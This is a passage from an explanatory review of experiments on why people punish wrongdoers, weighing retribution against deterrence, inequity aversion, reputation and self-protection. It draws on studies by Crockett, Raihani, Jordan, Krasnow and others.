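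Only 11 of the 65 witnesses to the unfair act paid anything to punish it. Two of them took away at least 4 dollars, enough to cancel the culprit's gain, as did 13 of the 61 victims. Witnesses thought the act was as unfair and wrong as victims did. They felt more envy than people who had seen nothing unfair, but were hardly any angrier.

The researchers then described the game to other people and asked them to imagine playing it:

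| | Witnesses who took at least $4 | Victims who took at least $4 | Witnesses' anger (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who played the game | 3% | 21% | 0.53 |
| Online participants who imagined it | 16% | 21% | 1.59 |
| Students who imagined it | 6% | 9% | 1.43 |

People who imagined being witnesses clearly expected to be angrier than real witnesses were. The evidence that they overestimated how much they would punish is much weaker. The large difference in punishment comes from the online participants, who were on average 15 years older than the students. Among students, the difference between 6 and 3 per cent could easily be chance, and those who imagined being victims predicted that they would punish less than real victims did.

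Pedersen and his co-authors changed several features at once, so they can't say which of them reduced punishment. Other experiments suggest that bystanders still punish when they have alternatives. Johan Almenberg and colleagues let bystanders reward as well as punish, and found a small amount of punishment when a player shared nothing. Sebastian Lotz and colleagues let bystanders pay to compensate the victim, to punish, or to do both. About 6 per cent only punished, 32 per cent only compensated, and around 40 per cent did both. So nearly half paid to punish, although they could have spent all of that money on the victim.

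The Miami game gave witnesses a practical reason to punish that the one-shot game lacks. They didn't know how many rounds there would be, so the same player might take money from them next. That makes their inaction more striking. The victims who punished may also have been trying to protect themselves, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they wanted retribution for its own sake.

The loss of 4 dollars in a game may be too small to anger a witness. In *The Unresponsive Avenger* (2018), Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough reported five experiments in which participants saw a stranger insult someone. People he insulted got angry and punished him, and people who saw him insult their friend did the same to a lesser extent. Those who saw him insult another stranger felt only modest anger, and in four of the five experiments they didn't punish him. In the other experiment, they may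 have punished him to avoid disapproval from other bystanders.

People's anger when a friend is insulted is hard to reconcile with the idea that they care only about the norm, because an insult breaks the same norm whoever the victim is. The anger could come from a desire for retribution that depends on caring about the victim. People could still want that retribution for its own sake, even if they seldom want it on behalf of strangers.

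### Bystanders outside the laboratory

Pedersen and colleagues (2020), in *When and Why Do Third Parties Punish Outside of the Lab?*, asked 1,294 people in the United States and Japan about real conflicts they had witnessed. Bystanders who didn't value the victim's welfare punished in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

The other 98 per cent may still have wanted the wrongdoer punished, but preferred that the police do it. Confronting a stranger in the street risks a fight, whereas a student in Zurich could punish anonymously for a few francs. The surveys and sentencing experiments asked people what courts should do, and those who favoured a long sentence didn't have to carry it out. So people can sincerely want the state to punish severely and yet be unwilling to pay much to punish anyone themselves.

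In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to punish in experiments, but found little evidence in anthropological and historical records that individuals do so on their own to maintain cooperation. Communities rely more on gossip, ridicule and shunning, or punish together, so that no individual bears much of the burden. The economist Simon Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works, because the threat alone deters most people. This could explain why there are few cases to record, but not why communities so often act together when they do punish.

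*Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, a newer survey of the records by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, supports part of Guala's case. They coded 3,961 passages by ethnographers about 60 mostly nonindustrial societies, and estimate that third parties punished offenders in 94 per cent of the societies and victims did in 67 per cent. Third parties also punished offenders in societies without courts or police. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, the whole camp might ridicule or shun an offender.

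Third-party punishment is therefore not rare in ethnographic records, though ethnographers may be more likely to record public punishments than private ones. But most of the punishment on behalf of the community was collective, with the group's approval. Garfield and colleagues conclude that this fits poorly with strong reciprocity, which predicts that individuals will punish on their own initiative. They also note that they can't tell from their data what motivated the punishers or what they lost by punishing. A camp might shun a thief because its members think he deserves it, because it will stop him stealing, or because nobody wants to be seen siding with him.

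### Choosing a punisher who makes things worse

People may also support punishment because they overestimate how well it works. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this with a game in which a giver has 20 dollars and keeps it all or splits it equally with a receiver. Some of the 950 givers played without a punisher. Others knew that a bystander could take 5 or 10 dollars from them whether or not they shared, and some of these givers also knew that the bystander would earn a bonus for taking it.

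The receiver gets either 10 dollars or nothing, so receivers' average earnings show what proportion of givers shared. About 58 per cent shared when there was no punisher. Adding an unpaid punisher made no difference (about 59 per cent shared), but adding a paid one reduced sharing to about 49 per cent.

Alam and Rai then let 399 receivers choose the kind of game they wanted to play, and told them to earn as much as possible by making the giver more likely to share:

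| Receiver's choice | Share who chose it | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punisher | 33% | $5.84 |
| Unpaid punisher | 24.5% | $5.93 |
| Paid punisher | 42.5% | $4.87 |

Most of those who wanted a paid punisher also asked for the heavier penalty. This combination was the most popular choice, but it had the lowest expected earnings, at 4.73 dollars, almost 20 per cent less than with no punisher.

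In a version of the game with repeated rounds, paid punishers penalized 72 per cent of selfish choices and 23 per cent of equal splits, while unpaid punishers penalized 51 per cent and 8 per cent. At those rates and with a 10-dollar penalty, a giver gains 5.70 dollars by keeping the money instead of sharing it under an unpaid punisher, and 5.10 dollars under a paid one. Paying the punisher should therefore have made givers slightly more willing to share. Instead, givers with a paid punisher shared less from the first round, before anyone had punished them. Alam and Rai think the bonus made givers doubt that sharing would protect them and see the game as about money. When the rules allowed punishers to penalize only selfish givers, sharing largely recovered.

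The researchers described the game to 286 other people and asked what they expected. Of these, 85 per cent thought a punisher would make givers more likely to share, and 63 per cent thought receivers would earn more with a paid punisher. If the receivers thought the same, they probably chose paid punishers because they misjudged the effects.

This supports the view that people want punishment because they believe it will achieve something else. Receivers may have kept choosing a punisher who cost them money because they wanted more cooperation and misjudged how to get it. The choice alone is also consistent with valuing punishment for its own sake, but if they misjudged, better information should change their choice.

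The experiment is weaker evidence about why people ordinarily punish. The goal of maximizing earnings came from the researchers' instructions, and receivers, unlike bystanders, stood to lose money if the giver was selfish. The researchers also didn't tell receivers how much each kind of game paid and then let them choose again. If some receivers had still wanted a paid punisher after learning that it would cost them about a dollar, they couldn't have been making the same mistake, and a desire for retribution would be one plausible explanation.

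## Games in which punishment cannot deter

Even one-shot games don't exclude deterrence, because a player who learns that he was fined may treat other people better outside the laboratory, as Crockett and colleagues point out. Raihani and Bshary note that someone who punishes purely as a general deterrent should punish only when others can see it. An experimenter can remove both deterrent motives by keeping the punishment secret, even from the person who loses the money.

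### Secret punishment

Crockett and colleagues did this in Zurich with a three-player game. The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23, and the game went as follows:

1. The punisher and another player each have 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply the money they entrust by a whole number between 2 and 6.
2. The trustee decides whether to return none, a quarter or half of the money that came from one of the two players. A computer decides how much the other one gets back.
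3. The punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any of it on punishing the trustee. Every 0.10 francs he spends takes 0.20 from the trustee.

The punisher was a possible victim when the trustee's decision was about the punisher's money, and a bystander when it was about the other player's money. In some games, the computer made both decisions, to control for dislike of unequal payoffs.

In the open games, the trustee learned from a written message whether the punisher had reduced his payment. In the hidden games he received no message, and he couldn't work it out from his earnings because he knew neither the multiplier nor how much of the other player's money the computer had returned. Suppose the multiplier is 4, so each player's 5 francs become 20. The trustee returns nothing to the punisher, and the computer returns half of the other player's money, which leaves the trustee with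 30 francs. If the punisher spends all 5 of his francs, the trustee ends up with 20. But he would also have ended up with 20 if the multiplier had been 2, the computer had returned nothing and nobody had punished him.

The punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment. Each then played 54 games with different partners, whose decisions the researchers had collected in advance. One game chosen at random counted for payment.

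The table lists the main comparisons, the motives that predict a difference in each, and the results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were causing differences. In each pair, the first p-value is for whether the men punished and the second is for how much they spent.

| Comparison | Motives that predict a difference | Victims | Bystanders |
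|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair against fair returns, open | Deterrence, retribution, dislike of unequal payoffs | < .001, < .001 | < .001, .002 |
| Unfair against fair returns, hidden | Retribution, dislike of unequal payoffs | .008, .001 | .017, .052 |
| Trustee's choice against computer's, hidden | Retribution | .027, .009 | .031, .035 |
| Open against hidden | Deterrence | .002, .003 | .019, .002 |

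Victims and bystanders both paid to punish unfair trustees in secret, and they punished those trustees more than ones whose equally unfair choice had been made by the computer. Neither deterrence nor a dislike of unequal payoffs can explain this. The evidence is weaker for bystanders. Their spending on secret punishment was just short of statistically significant at the usual .05 level, and they punished a deliberate choice more than the computer's only when the trustee had returned nothing.

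Victims also spent more than bystanders to secretly punish trustees who returned nothing (p = .008). But they weren't willing to pay a larger premium than bystanders to let the trustee know he had been punished. If the men had been thinking only about what a selfish trustee deserves, it shouldn't have mattered whose money he kept. So part of the victims' secret punishment looks more like revenge than desert.

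The men punished more when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they also wanted to deter him or to tell him that he had broken a norm. Crockett and colleagues mention that the men may also have wanted the news to hurt him. In that case, some of the extra punishment was retributive, and the hidden games underestimate the retributive motive.

Afterwards the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving retribution an average of 1.75 and deterrence 3.06. Men who rated deterrence higher spent more on open punishment than on secret punishment (a correlation of 0.42). Ratings of retribution had no relation to spending on secret punishment (0.02), or to anything else about how the men punished. The difference between the two correlations is only borderline significant, so it doesn't establish that people understand one motive and not the other. But the low ratings of retribution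 are hard to reconcile with the money the men spent in secret. They may not have recognized the motive, or may not have wanted to admit to it.

### Penalties that come too late

Punishment also cannot deter if players learn of it only after everyone has acted. Tan and Xiao (2018), in *Third-Party Punishment*, tested this in Pittsburgh with pairs of players who chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earned 30 tokens if both cooperated and 20 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 15 and the defector 40. Either player could then request a penalty for the other, and an outsider decided whether to approve it and how much to take. An approved request cost the requester 5 tokens and the outsider nothing. The outsider's pay came from a random draw that he learned about only at the end, so he couldn't have been punishing to narrow a gap between his earnings and a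 player's.

In half of the conditions, the players saw the outsider's decisions before choosing, so the threat of a penalty could make them cooperate. In the other half, they saw them only afterwards. The outsider was either one person or a group of three who had to agree, and who could discuss the matter by online chat. This is how often outsiders approved a request to punish a defector:

| Outsider | Players saw the penalties after choosing | Players saw the penalties before choosing |
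|---|---|---|
| One person | 57% | 59% |
| Group of three | 24% | 43% |

Tan and Xiao infer that few individuals punish only to deter, while a significant proportion of groups do. The samples are small for this conclusion, with 29 to 31 individuals or groups in each condition. Given the usual margin of error, the threat could have raised individuals' approvals by as much as 17 percentage points, close to the 19 points seen in groups. A direct test of whether groups responded more than individuals gave a p-value of .07, even though the test was one-sided, which makes a difference easier to find.

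Approving a penalty isn't clear evidence of retribution either, because the outsider knew that one of the players wanted it and was willing to pay for it. Taking individuals and groups together, outsiders approved 46 per cent of requests to punish defectors, but they also approved 32 per cent of requests to punish cooperators, so some of them were probably approving penalties just because a player had asked.

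Better evidence of desert is that people punished defectors more heavily for betraying a cooperator, which does more harm than defecting against another defector. When the penalty came too late to influence anyone, they approved 76 per cent of requests by a cooperator to punish a defector, and took 18.6 tokens on average. When one defector asked them to punish another, they approved 44 per cent of requests and took 4.9 tokens.

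The groups' chats give some idea of why they punished less. Groups usually followed the first proposal made in the chat, rejecting the penalty in 39 of the 40 cases where that proposal was to reject it and approving it in 45 of the 53 where it was to approve. Tan and Xiao suggest that people expect others to disapprove of punishment that serves no purpose, and so hesitate to propose it. This would fit the decisions that groups made without chatting. They approved 21 per cent of cooperators' requests when the penalty came too late to deter and 38 per cent when it could deter, although that difference could be chance.

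In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) delayed telling some players how much they had been punished. Their 132 participants in Boston played a public-goods game, in which players pay into a common pot. They played in groups of four that changed at random after every round, and each player had 20 tokens per round. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with less. After seeing what the others had paid in, players could spend tokens to punish them, and each token spent took three from the player punished. In some sessions, players learned after each round how much others had deducted from their earnings. In the rest, they learned only the total, after ten rounds.

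When news of the punishment came too late to affect later rounds, the share of players who punished in an average round was about 13 percentage points higher than without the delay, and contributions were about 4 tokens higher. If players were punishing to improve behaviour in later rounds, whether for themselves or for others, the delay should have made them punish less.

Fudenberg and Pathak couldn't explain the increase, and it may be due to chance differences in who came to which session. Participants learned of punishment immediately in only two of the six sessions. One of those took place on the same day as a delayed session, and contributions were similarly low in both. It is safer to conclude that the delay didn't reduce punishment.

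The delayed sessions continued for another ten rounds after the news, so punishment in the first ten could still have had some effect. But players punished about as often in the second ten rounds, and nearly a third of them punished in the last round. They could still have hoped to influence behaviour outside the laboratory, since the others eventually learned their totals. But nobody learned in which rounds the deductions had occurred, so the lesson would have been unclear.

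*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes the punishers as people who enjoy punishing, out of anger or a desire for retribution. The design doesn't rule out that they punish because they dislike unequal payoffs. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, he earns 44 tokens and they earn 24 each. Each token that a contributor spends on punishing him reduces the gap between their two payoffs by two tokens.

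*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports a similar game in which some participants knew they would later learn how the other players felt about their contributions and what they would do in a similar game. Among the 203 people who had understood the rules, this made no difference to how much they spent on punishment. The result fits a desire for retribution, but it is weak evidence against deterrence, because people can punish to teach someone a lesson without needing to find out whether it worked.

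### Catching up with the thief

Cheats usually end up richer than the people they cheat, so in most games a person who wants retribution and a person who dislikes unequal payoffs will punish the same players. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated these motives by letting some players steal from richer ones. The 280 potential victims each had 70 cents. The other player had 10, 30 or 70 cents and could take 20 from the victim, so a thief ended up poorer than the victim, equal to the victim or richer. Victims could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the other player. Theft increased punishment only when it left the thief richer, which suggested that victims cared about falling behind and not about the loss itself.

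A larger experiment gave a more mixed answer. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, recruited 2,456 potential victims and varied what their money could buy. For some of them, every 5 cents spent on punishment took 15 from the other player. For the rest it took only 5, so punishing could hurt a thief but couldn't narrow the gap. The table shows the percentage who punished:

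| What the other player did | 5 cents takes away 15 | 5 cents takes away 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stole nothing | 4% | 3% |
| Stole, but ended up no richer than the victim | 19% | 6% |
| Stole, and ended up richer than the victim | 34% | 10% |

When victims had fallen behind and could catch up, the most common choice among those who punished was exactly the amount that made the two payoffs equal, so they were clearly comparing payoffs. But nearly a fifth of victims punished a thief who was no richer than they were, and these victims were most likely to choose the heaviest penalty available. A few also paid to punish when they could not catch up. Bone and Raihani conclude that both revenge and a desire for equality motivate punishment. The fall from 34 to 10 per cent doesn't show how much each contributes, because the less effective punishment could not equalize payoffs and also gave anyone who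 wanted revenge less for their money.

In both of these experiments, participants could fall behind only by being robbed. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, added a case in which they fell behind without being robbed. The 309 American participants started with 100 points each and read that another player, who didn't really exist, had either taken 20 of their points, destroyed 20 of their points without gaining anything, or added 20 points to his own score without reducing anyone else's. They could then deduct 30 points from him without losing any of their own.

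When the other player ended up richer, 75 per cent of participants punished him for taking their points and 63 per cent for destroying them, but only 18 per cent punished a harmless gain. About as many punished a harmless gain when he was no richer than they were, so seeing someone else get ahead provoked little punishment. Inequality mattered mainly after a theft. When the thief ended up level with them, 47 per cent punished him, compared with 75 per cent when he ended up richer.

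### Six games and two thousand people

These experiments compare averages, so they can't show how many people have each motive. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tried to count them in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, using representative samples of 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States. Each participant played six short online games. In each game, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants decided for both cases whether to spend 10 pence to take money, usually 30 pence, from that player.

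In three of the games, the theft left the thief poorer than the participant, level or richer. In another, a computer decided whether he stole. In another, the participant's 10 pence took away only 10, and in the last, the victim was a third person. This makes twelve decisions in all, and Claessens and colleagues worked out which pattern of decisions each motive predicts. They assigned a motive only to people who matched a pattern exactly:

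| Pattern | Whom it punishes | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Avoid having less | A thief who ends up richer than the participant | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Egalitarian | Thieves, where this makes everyone's payoffs more equal | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Norm-enforcing | Everyone who chose to steal, whoever the victim was | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Deterrent | Everyone who chose to steal from the participant | 0.9% | 0.6% |
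| Revenge | Everyone who took the participant's money, even if a computer chose | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| No pattern | – | 42.2% | 39.0% |

Six more people tried to get ahead of the other player or improve their relative position. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people punish more often to equalize payoffs than to change behaviour.

The study can't separate a wish to uphold a norm from a wish to give thieves what they deserve. Either wish should lead someone to punish everyone who chose to steal, whoever the victim was, and to spare players for whom the computer chose. About 1 per cent of participants exactly followed this pattern, which the study labels norm-enforcing.

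Such a strict test is easy to fail. A person who follows a pattern but slips in 5 per cent of her decisions will get all twelve right only about 54 per cent of the time. Someone who wants every thief punished, but declines to punish in the one game where spending 10 pence takes only 10 pence from the thief, also fits no pattern. Of the 1,137 people who punished at least once, 816 fitted none, so the researchers could assign a motive to little more than a quarter of the punishers. When they used a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips, the egalitarian pattern was still the most common form of punishment, but the norm-enforcing pattern came next, together with attempts to get ahead.

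The patterns that equalize payoffs are open to Marczyk's objection. In all six games, the other player could end up richer than the participant only by stealing, so nobody had the chance to punish a richer player who had done no harm. The egalitarian pattern could even reflect ideas about desert. It requires punishing thieves only in the two games in which the thief ends up richer than his victim. A participant might think these thefts are the worst, and that a player with 10 pence who takes 20 from someone with 70 hardly deserves a penalty.

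Another common pattern, which the researchers hadn't predicted, was to punish only the thief who stole from a third person. Revenge and self-protection can't easily explain this pattern. But the theft in that game also created the largest gap between two players, and the participant had more money to start with, so it isn't clear what these people were responding to.

Participants' stated motives were somewhat related to what they did. This was true of the norm-enforcing and egalitarian patterns, but not clearly of deterrence. In Zurich, by contrast, deterrence was the only motive that men reported with any accuracy. It remains uncertain how well people know why they punish.

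### Why the results differ

The Zurich experiment found clear evidence of retribution, while the British and American study found hardly anyone who fitted the pattern expected of people who punish because it is deserved. Much of this difference comes from how the studies measured the motive. The Zurich experiment compared average punishment of fair and unfair trustees, which can reveal a motive that only some people have. If 20 of its 111 men had each spent a franc on secretly punishing an unfair trustee and the other 91 had never punished anyone, the average would still have been higher for unfair trustees, although more than four in five men had no interest in punishing. The British and American study counted only people whose twelve decisions matched the pattern exactly, which misses many who have the motive.

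The price of punishment only partly explains why participants punished more in some studies than in others. Punishment was free for the outsiders in Pittsburgh and for Marczyk's participants, which helps to explain why so many of them punished. But in Zurich, each franc spent on punishment took away only two. The British and American participants got a better rate than that in five of their six games, though many of them may still have abstained to save money. Claessens and colleagues report that 72 per cent of those who never punished said they would have done so if it were free, but also that agreement with this statement was low among participants generally, so the effect of price is unclear.

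The stakes and the wrongs also differed. A trustee in Zurich could keep 10 to 30 francs that had grown from money someone had entrusted to him, while an online thief took 20 pence from a person who usually had more than he did. Of the online participants, 38 per cent doubted that their decisions had real consequences for anyone. Claessens and colleagues point out that people tend to behave similarly in games with real and hypothetical money, so these doubts may not have mattered much. The samples could matter more, because the men in Zurich were mostly in their twenties, while the British and American participants were men and women with an average age of about 46.

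The findings about unequal payoffs are easier to reconcile with retribution than the papers' titles suggest. In Zurich, a trustee who returned nothing always ended up richer than the punisher, so the hidden games show that people punish a wrongdoer who has ended up richer, and that they punish him less if a computer made the choice. The online games show that victims punish a thief more when he ends up richer than they do. Marczyk's results suggest that deliberate harm is enough to provoke punishment when punishing is free, while a harmless advantage usually isn't. Together, these results fit people who mind most when someone profits from wronging another person. Such people care about payoffs, but unlike people who simply dislike inequality, they also care how the other player got his money.

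## Reputation and self-protection as explanations of bystander punishment

A bystander who pays to punish someone for wronging a stranger in a laboratory experiment seems to get nothing in return. Outside the laboratory, though, punishing may lead other people to trust him more or deter the wrongdoer from wronging him too. If bystanders punish to get these benefits, they don't want retribution for its own sake.

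### Punishment as a signal of trustworthiness

Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage (Op-Ed)* gives the example of Dan, who tells off Ted for browsing Facebook at work. Their colleague Charlotte may conclude that Dan wouldn't slack off on a project with her. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model. A Chooser decides whether to accept a Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning they do best by cooperating when trusted, while the others do best by cheating. The Chooser can't tell them apart, but she can see who has punished other people's selfishness.

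Punishing is evidence that someone is trustworthy only if trustworthy people tend to lose less by doing it. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. Punishing can earn gratitude from the victim or a reward from a leader, and these benefits should be larger for people who already gain from cooperating. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them if the wrongdoer retaliates.

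Suppose that 50 of 100 Signallers are trustworthy, and that a Chooser gains 1 point from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to a cheat. Accepting everyone would lose her 50 points. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the trustworthy Signallers and 10 per cent of the cheats would lose less by punishing than they would gain from a new partner. Then 20 trustworthy Signallers and 5 cheats will punish. Accepting all the punishers earns the Chooser 20 − 10 = 10 points, while accepting all the others loses her 60. Choosers should therefore accept only punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for anyone who loses little by it.

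The result changes if Signallers can also help strangers. Suppose that helping is easy for 80 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of cheats, whether or not they find punishing easy. On average, 4 trustworthy people and 4.5 cheats will then punish without helping, and Choosers would lose 5 points by accepting them. Choosers would gain 15 points by accepting the 24 trustworthy people and 4.5 cheats who help without punishing. Choosers therefore do best by considering only whether someone helps, so punishing no longer improves anyone's reputation.

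Jordan and colleagues tested this prediction online. In a version of the game with a bystander, some participants could only pay to punish a player who hadn't shared his money, some could only share, and some could punish one person and share with another. A Chooser who knew what they had done then decided how much money to entrust to them. The researchers tripled that amount, and the participants decided how much to return.

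| | Could only punish | Could punish and help |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra money entrusted to punishers (percentage points) | 16 | 4 |
| Extra money punishers returned (percentage points) | 8 | −0.3 |

When punishing was the only available signal, Choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When helping was also possible, Choosers relied mostly on whether people had helped. They entrusted 37 points more to people who had helped, and those people returned 22 points more. Being able to punish didn't make people help less.

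The fall from 41 to 30 per cent suggests that some people punish partly for the sake of their reputation. But 30 per cent still punished when doing so did little for their reputation, so they probably had other motives too.

In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) let bystanders pay to punish participants who had been led to wrong others. Bystanders punished more when they had an audience, even if it was only the experimenter. Players in many economic games are anonymous to each other but not necessarily to the researchers, so some of the punishment in those games may be an attempt to look good to the researchers.

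### When nobody is watching

People also punish when it can't affect their reputation. In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) suggest that people follow a heuristic of behaving as if their reputation were at stake, because it usually is. Checking whether anyone will find out takes effort, and people who seem to calculate before doing the right thing make a bad impression.

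They give the example of someone who missed her colleagues' collection for the homeless because she was in a meeting. Later, among strangers, she sees a man insult a homeless person. If her colleagues were there, rebuking him would do more for her reputation than if she had been able to donate. They aren't there, but out of habit she may still be angrier than if she had had that chance.

Jordan and Rand tested this with anonymous games that had no Chooser. Participants learned or imagined that a player had refused to share 30 cents. They rated their outrage, decided whether to pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the player, or, in one experiment, did both. About half of them had a chance to share money with somebody else. In seven experiments with 8,440 people, outrage averaged 35 out of 100 among those who couldn't share and 30 among those who could. In four experiments with 6,076 people,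 32 per cent of those who couldn't share punished the player, compared with 27 per cent of those who could.

The selfish player had done the same thing in both conditions, so people who were responding only to what he deserved should have been equally outraged in both. The differences remained even when the researchers left out participants who said they believed, mistakenly, that other players could affect their earnings.

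Hypocrisy is harder to rule out, because someone who has just kept her own money may be reluctant to condemn another person for doing the same. About two weeks after one experiment, the researchers gave 2,056 participants from it a chance to share, and treated those who did as people who would have shared the first time. Among them, those who had no chance to share in the original experiment had been angrier than those who had one, so hypocrisy can't fully explain the difference in anger. It might still explain the difference in punishment, which was not statistically significant in this group.

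The effect on punishment came mainly from people who seemed to think less carefully. When people couldn't share, the odds of punishing were 59 per cent higher among those who got at least one question about the rules wrong, but only 13 per cent higher, which could be chance, among those who answered every question correctly. Measuring carefulness with sums that have tempting wrong answers gave similar results. When a Chooser really was watching, careful people responded to the chance to help as much as others did. Careful people seem to stop following the heuristic when it can't benefit them.

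This is some evidence that reflection weakens the influence of reputation. But the careful participants still sometimes punished in the anonymous games, which we wouldn't expect if a reputation heuristic were the only reason people punish. The heuristic could also explain more of the punishment than the difference between 32 and 27 per cent suggests, because punishment is still a signal, though a weaker one, when people also have a chance to share.

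### Signing without reading the other side

People who want wrongdoers to get what they deserve have a reason to find out whether the accused did wrong, but people who mainly want approval may not bother. Jordan and Kteily (2023) investigated this with real petitions in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*. Democrats could sign a petition to fire either a professor accused of racist tweets or the Los Angeles police chief. Republicans could sign one asking Amazon to remove "Blue Lives Murder" merchandise. Before deciding, both groups could open news articles that gave the other side.

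In one pair of studies, a strong supporter of the participant's party would decide how much of 50 cents to give the participant. For some participants, this observer would know whether they had signed:

| | Observer doesn't know who signed | Observer knows who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who signed | 19% | 30% |
| Republicans who signed | 15% | 25% |
| Democrats who signed without opening an article | 10% | 16% |
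| Republicans who signed without opening an article | 12% | 20% |

More than a third of the signatures the observer could see were therefore due to the observer. When the observer only leaned towards the party, signing increased by 4 or 5 points, which could be chance.

But more participants opened an article when the observer would also know whether they had done so (49 per cent compared with 41 among Democrats, and 28 compared with 15 among Republicans), so they weren't trying to impress anyone by ignoring the other side. Observers considered people who signed without reading the other side more loyal to the cause, but less fair and less competent. Being watched made people more willing to sign, and some of them signed without reading first.

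Signing a petition isn't always punishment. A person may want Amazon to stop selling a shirt because it offends people, without wanting anyone to suffer for selling it.

Jordan and Kteily (2024) found in *Punitive but Discerning* that an audience can lead people to punish even when it is unclear whether the target deserves it, including people who personally doubt that the punishment is right. Those people can't be acting only on their own view of what the target deserves. But an audience increased punishment at least as much when the target clearly deserved it, and participants expected punishment in those cases to make a better impression. So people who punish for approval still consider whether the target deserves it, because they expect their audience to care.

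### When punishing doesn't improve a reputation

The reputational benefits of punishing are less reliable than the 2016 experiment might suggest. Jordan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which punishing did little to increase trust, and another in which punishers were no more trustworthy than anyone else. They point out that participants in both experiments could also help others, so their model predicts these results.

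Helping the victim often makes a better impression than punishing the offender. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, report 24 studies with more than 21,000 people. Observers, even punitive ones, preferred to cooperate with bystanders who compensated victims rather than with those who punished offenders. A bystander who knew this and wanted only a good reputation would spend his money on the victim. But nearly half of Lotz and colleagues' bystanders, who could have compensated the victim, paid to punish. Either they didn't know what would impress people most or they wanted something besides a good reputation.

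Punishing can also harm a reputation. *Chronic monitoring for wrongdoing as a signal of immoral character*, a summary by the journal OBHDP of research published in 2025, describes six main studies in which people who punished and were always on the lookout for wrongdoing consistently suffered damage to their reputations. The researchers propose that constant monitoring makes people seem eager to punish rather than reform others, or to bring others down to raise themselves. If observers dislike an obvious appetite for retribution, people who have one may hide it, which would make their stated motives even less reliable.

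### Punishing to protect oneself

A bystander may also punish because he expects to be the next victim. In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) argue that humans evolved in small groups, where someone who mistreated one person would probably meet the witnesses again. Witnesses who punished him could deter him from mistreating them.

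In the first study, 119 people in California decided how to divide 10 dollars with a recipient and how much of 5 dollars to spend on punishing other people's divisions. To measure how much the dividers valued the other players, the researchers asked them to choose between money for themselves and a larger sum for the recipient or the punisher. People who gave the recipient less also valued the punisher less (a correlation of 0.43), so a bystander can learn something about how a person would treat him from how that person treats a stranger. Punishers guessed that less generous dividers valued them less, and the less they thought a divider valued them, the more they punished.

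That study can't show that people punished out of self-interest. Their guesses about how much the divider valued the recipient were almost the same as their guesses about how much the divider valued the punishers themselves, and predicted punishment at least as well. They may just have been angry on the recipient's behalf.

The second study separated the two. Dividers gave each of several people either 10 or 50 cents out of a dollar. Some punishers saw only how a divider had treated two strangers, and they punished more when he had treated either of them badly. Others saw how he had treated them and one stranger. Their own treatment clearly affected how much they punished. The effect of the stranger's treatment was about one-seventh as large and could have been due to chance.

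Krasnow and colleagues think this also counts against signalling, because someone who has received a fair share and still pays to punish the mistreatment of a stranger shows an especially disinterested commitment to fairness, yet people did little such punishing. This result fits the finding that witnesses seldom punish someone for insulting a stranger. It also fits *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012), which found that where a theory of personal gain from cooperation and a theory about maintaining group norms made different predictions, participants' behaviour matched the first.

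But people who had been treated badly were victims, and victims may want retribution more strongly than bystanders do. People who had received a fair share may have been reluctant to punish someone who had been good to them. That reluctance wouldn't explain why how the stranger was treated made so little difference to people who had been treated badly themselves, but this part of the study had about 100 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

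Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, tested the self-protection account by varying who was friends with whom. Students in China imagined that a friend or a stranger had divided 100 yuan unfairly with someone else, and could spend up to 50 yuan to punish him. They punished friends less than strangers, but they punished a friend more for cheating one of his own friends than for cheating a stranger. The researchers suggest that bystanders feel threatened in this case because a man who cheats one friend might cheat another. Participants generally punished more when the wrongdoer had the same relationship with them as with the victim, and their ratings of how threatened they felt statistically explained the difference.

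Desert could also explain the harsher punishment of a friend who cheats his friend, since many people think it is worse to betray a friend than to cheat a stranger. A better test would compare two people the bystander doesn't know, one who cheats his own friend and one who cheats a stranger. The betrayal seems to deserve more punishment, but the man who cheats strangers is the greater threat to the bystander. Ratings of threat don't separate the two explanations either, because people who are angry at someone may also judge him more dangerous.

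### What would count against an intrinsic motive

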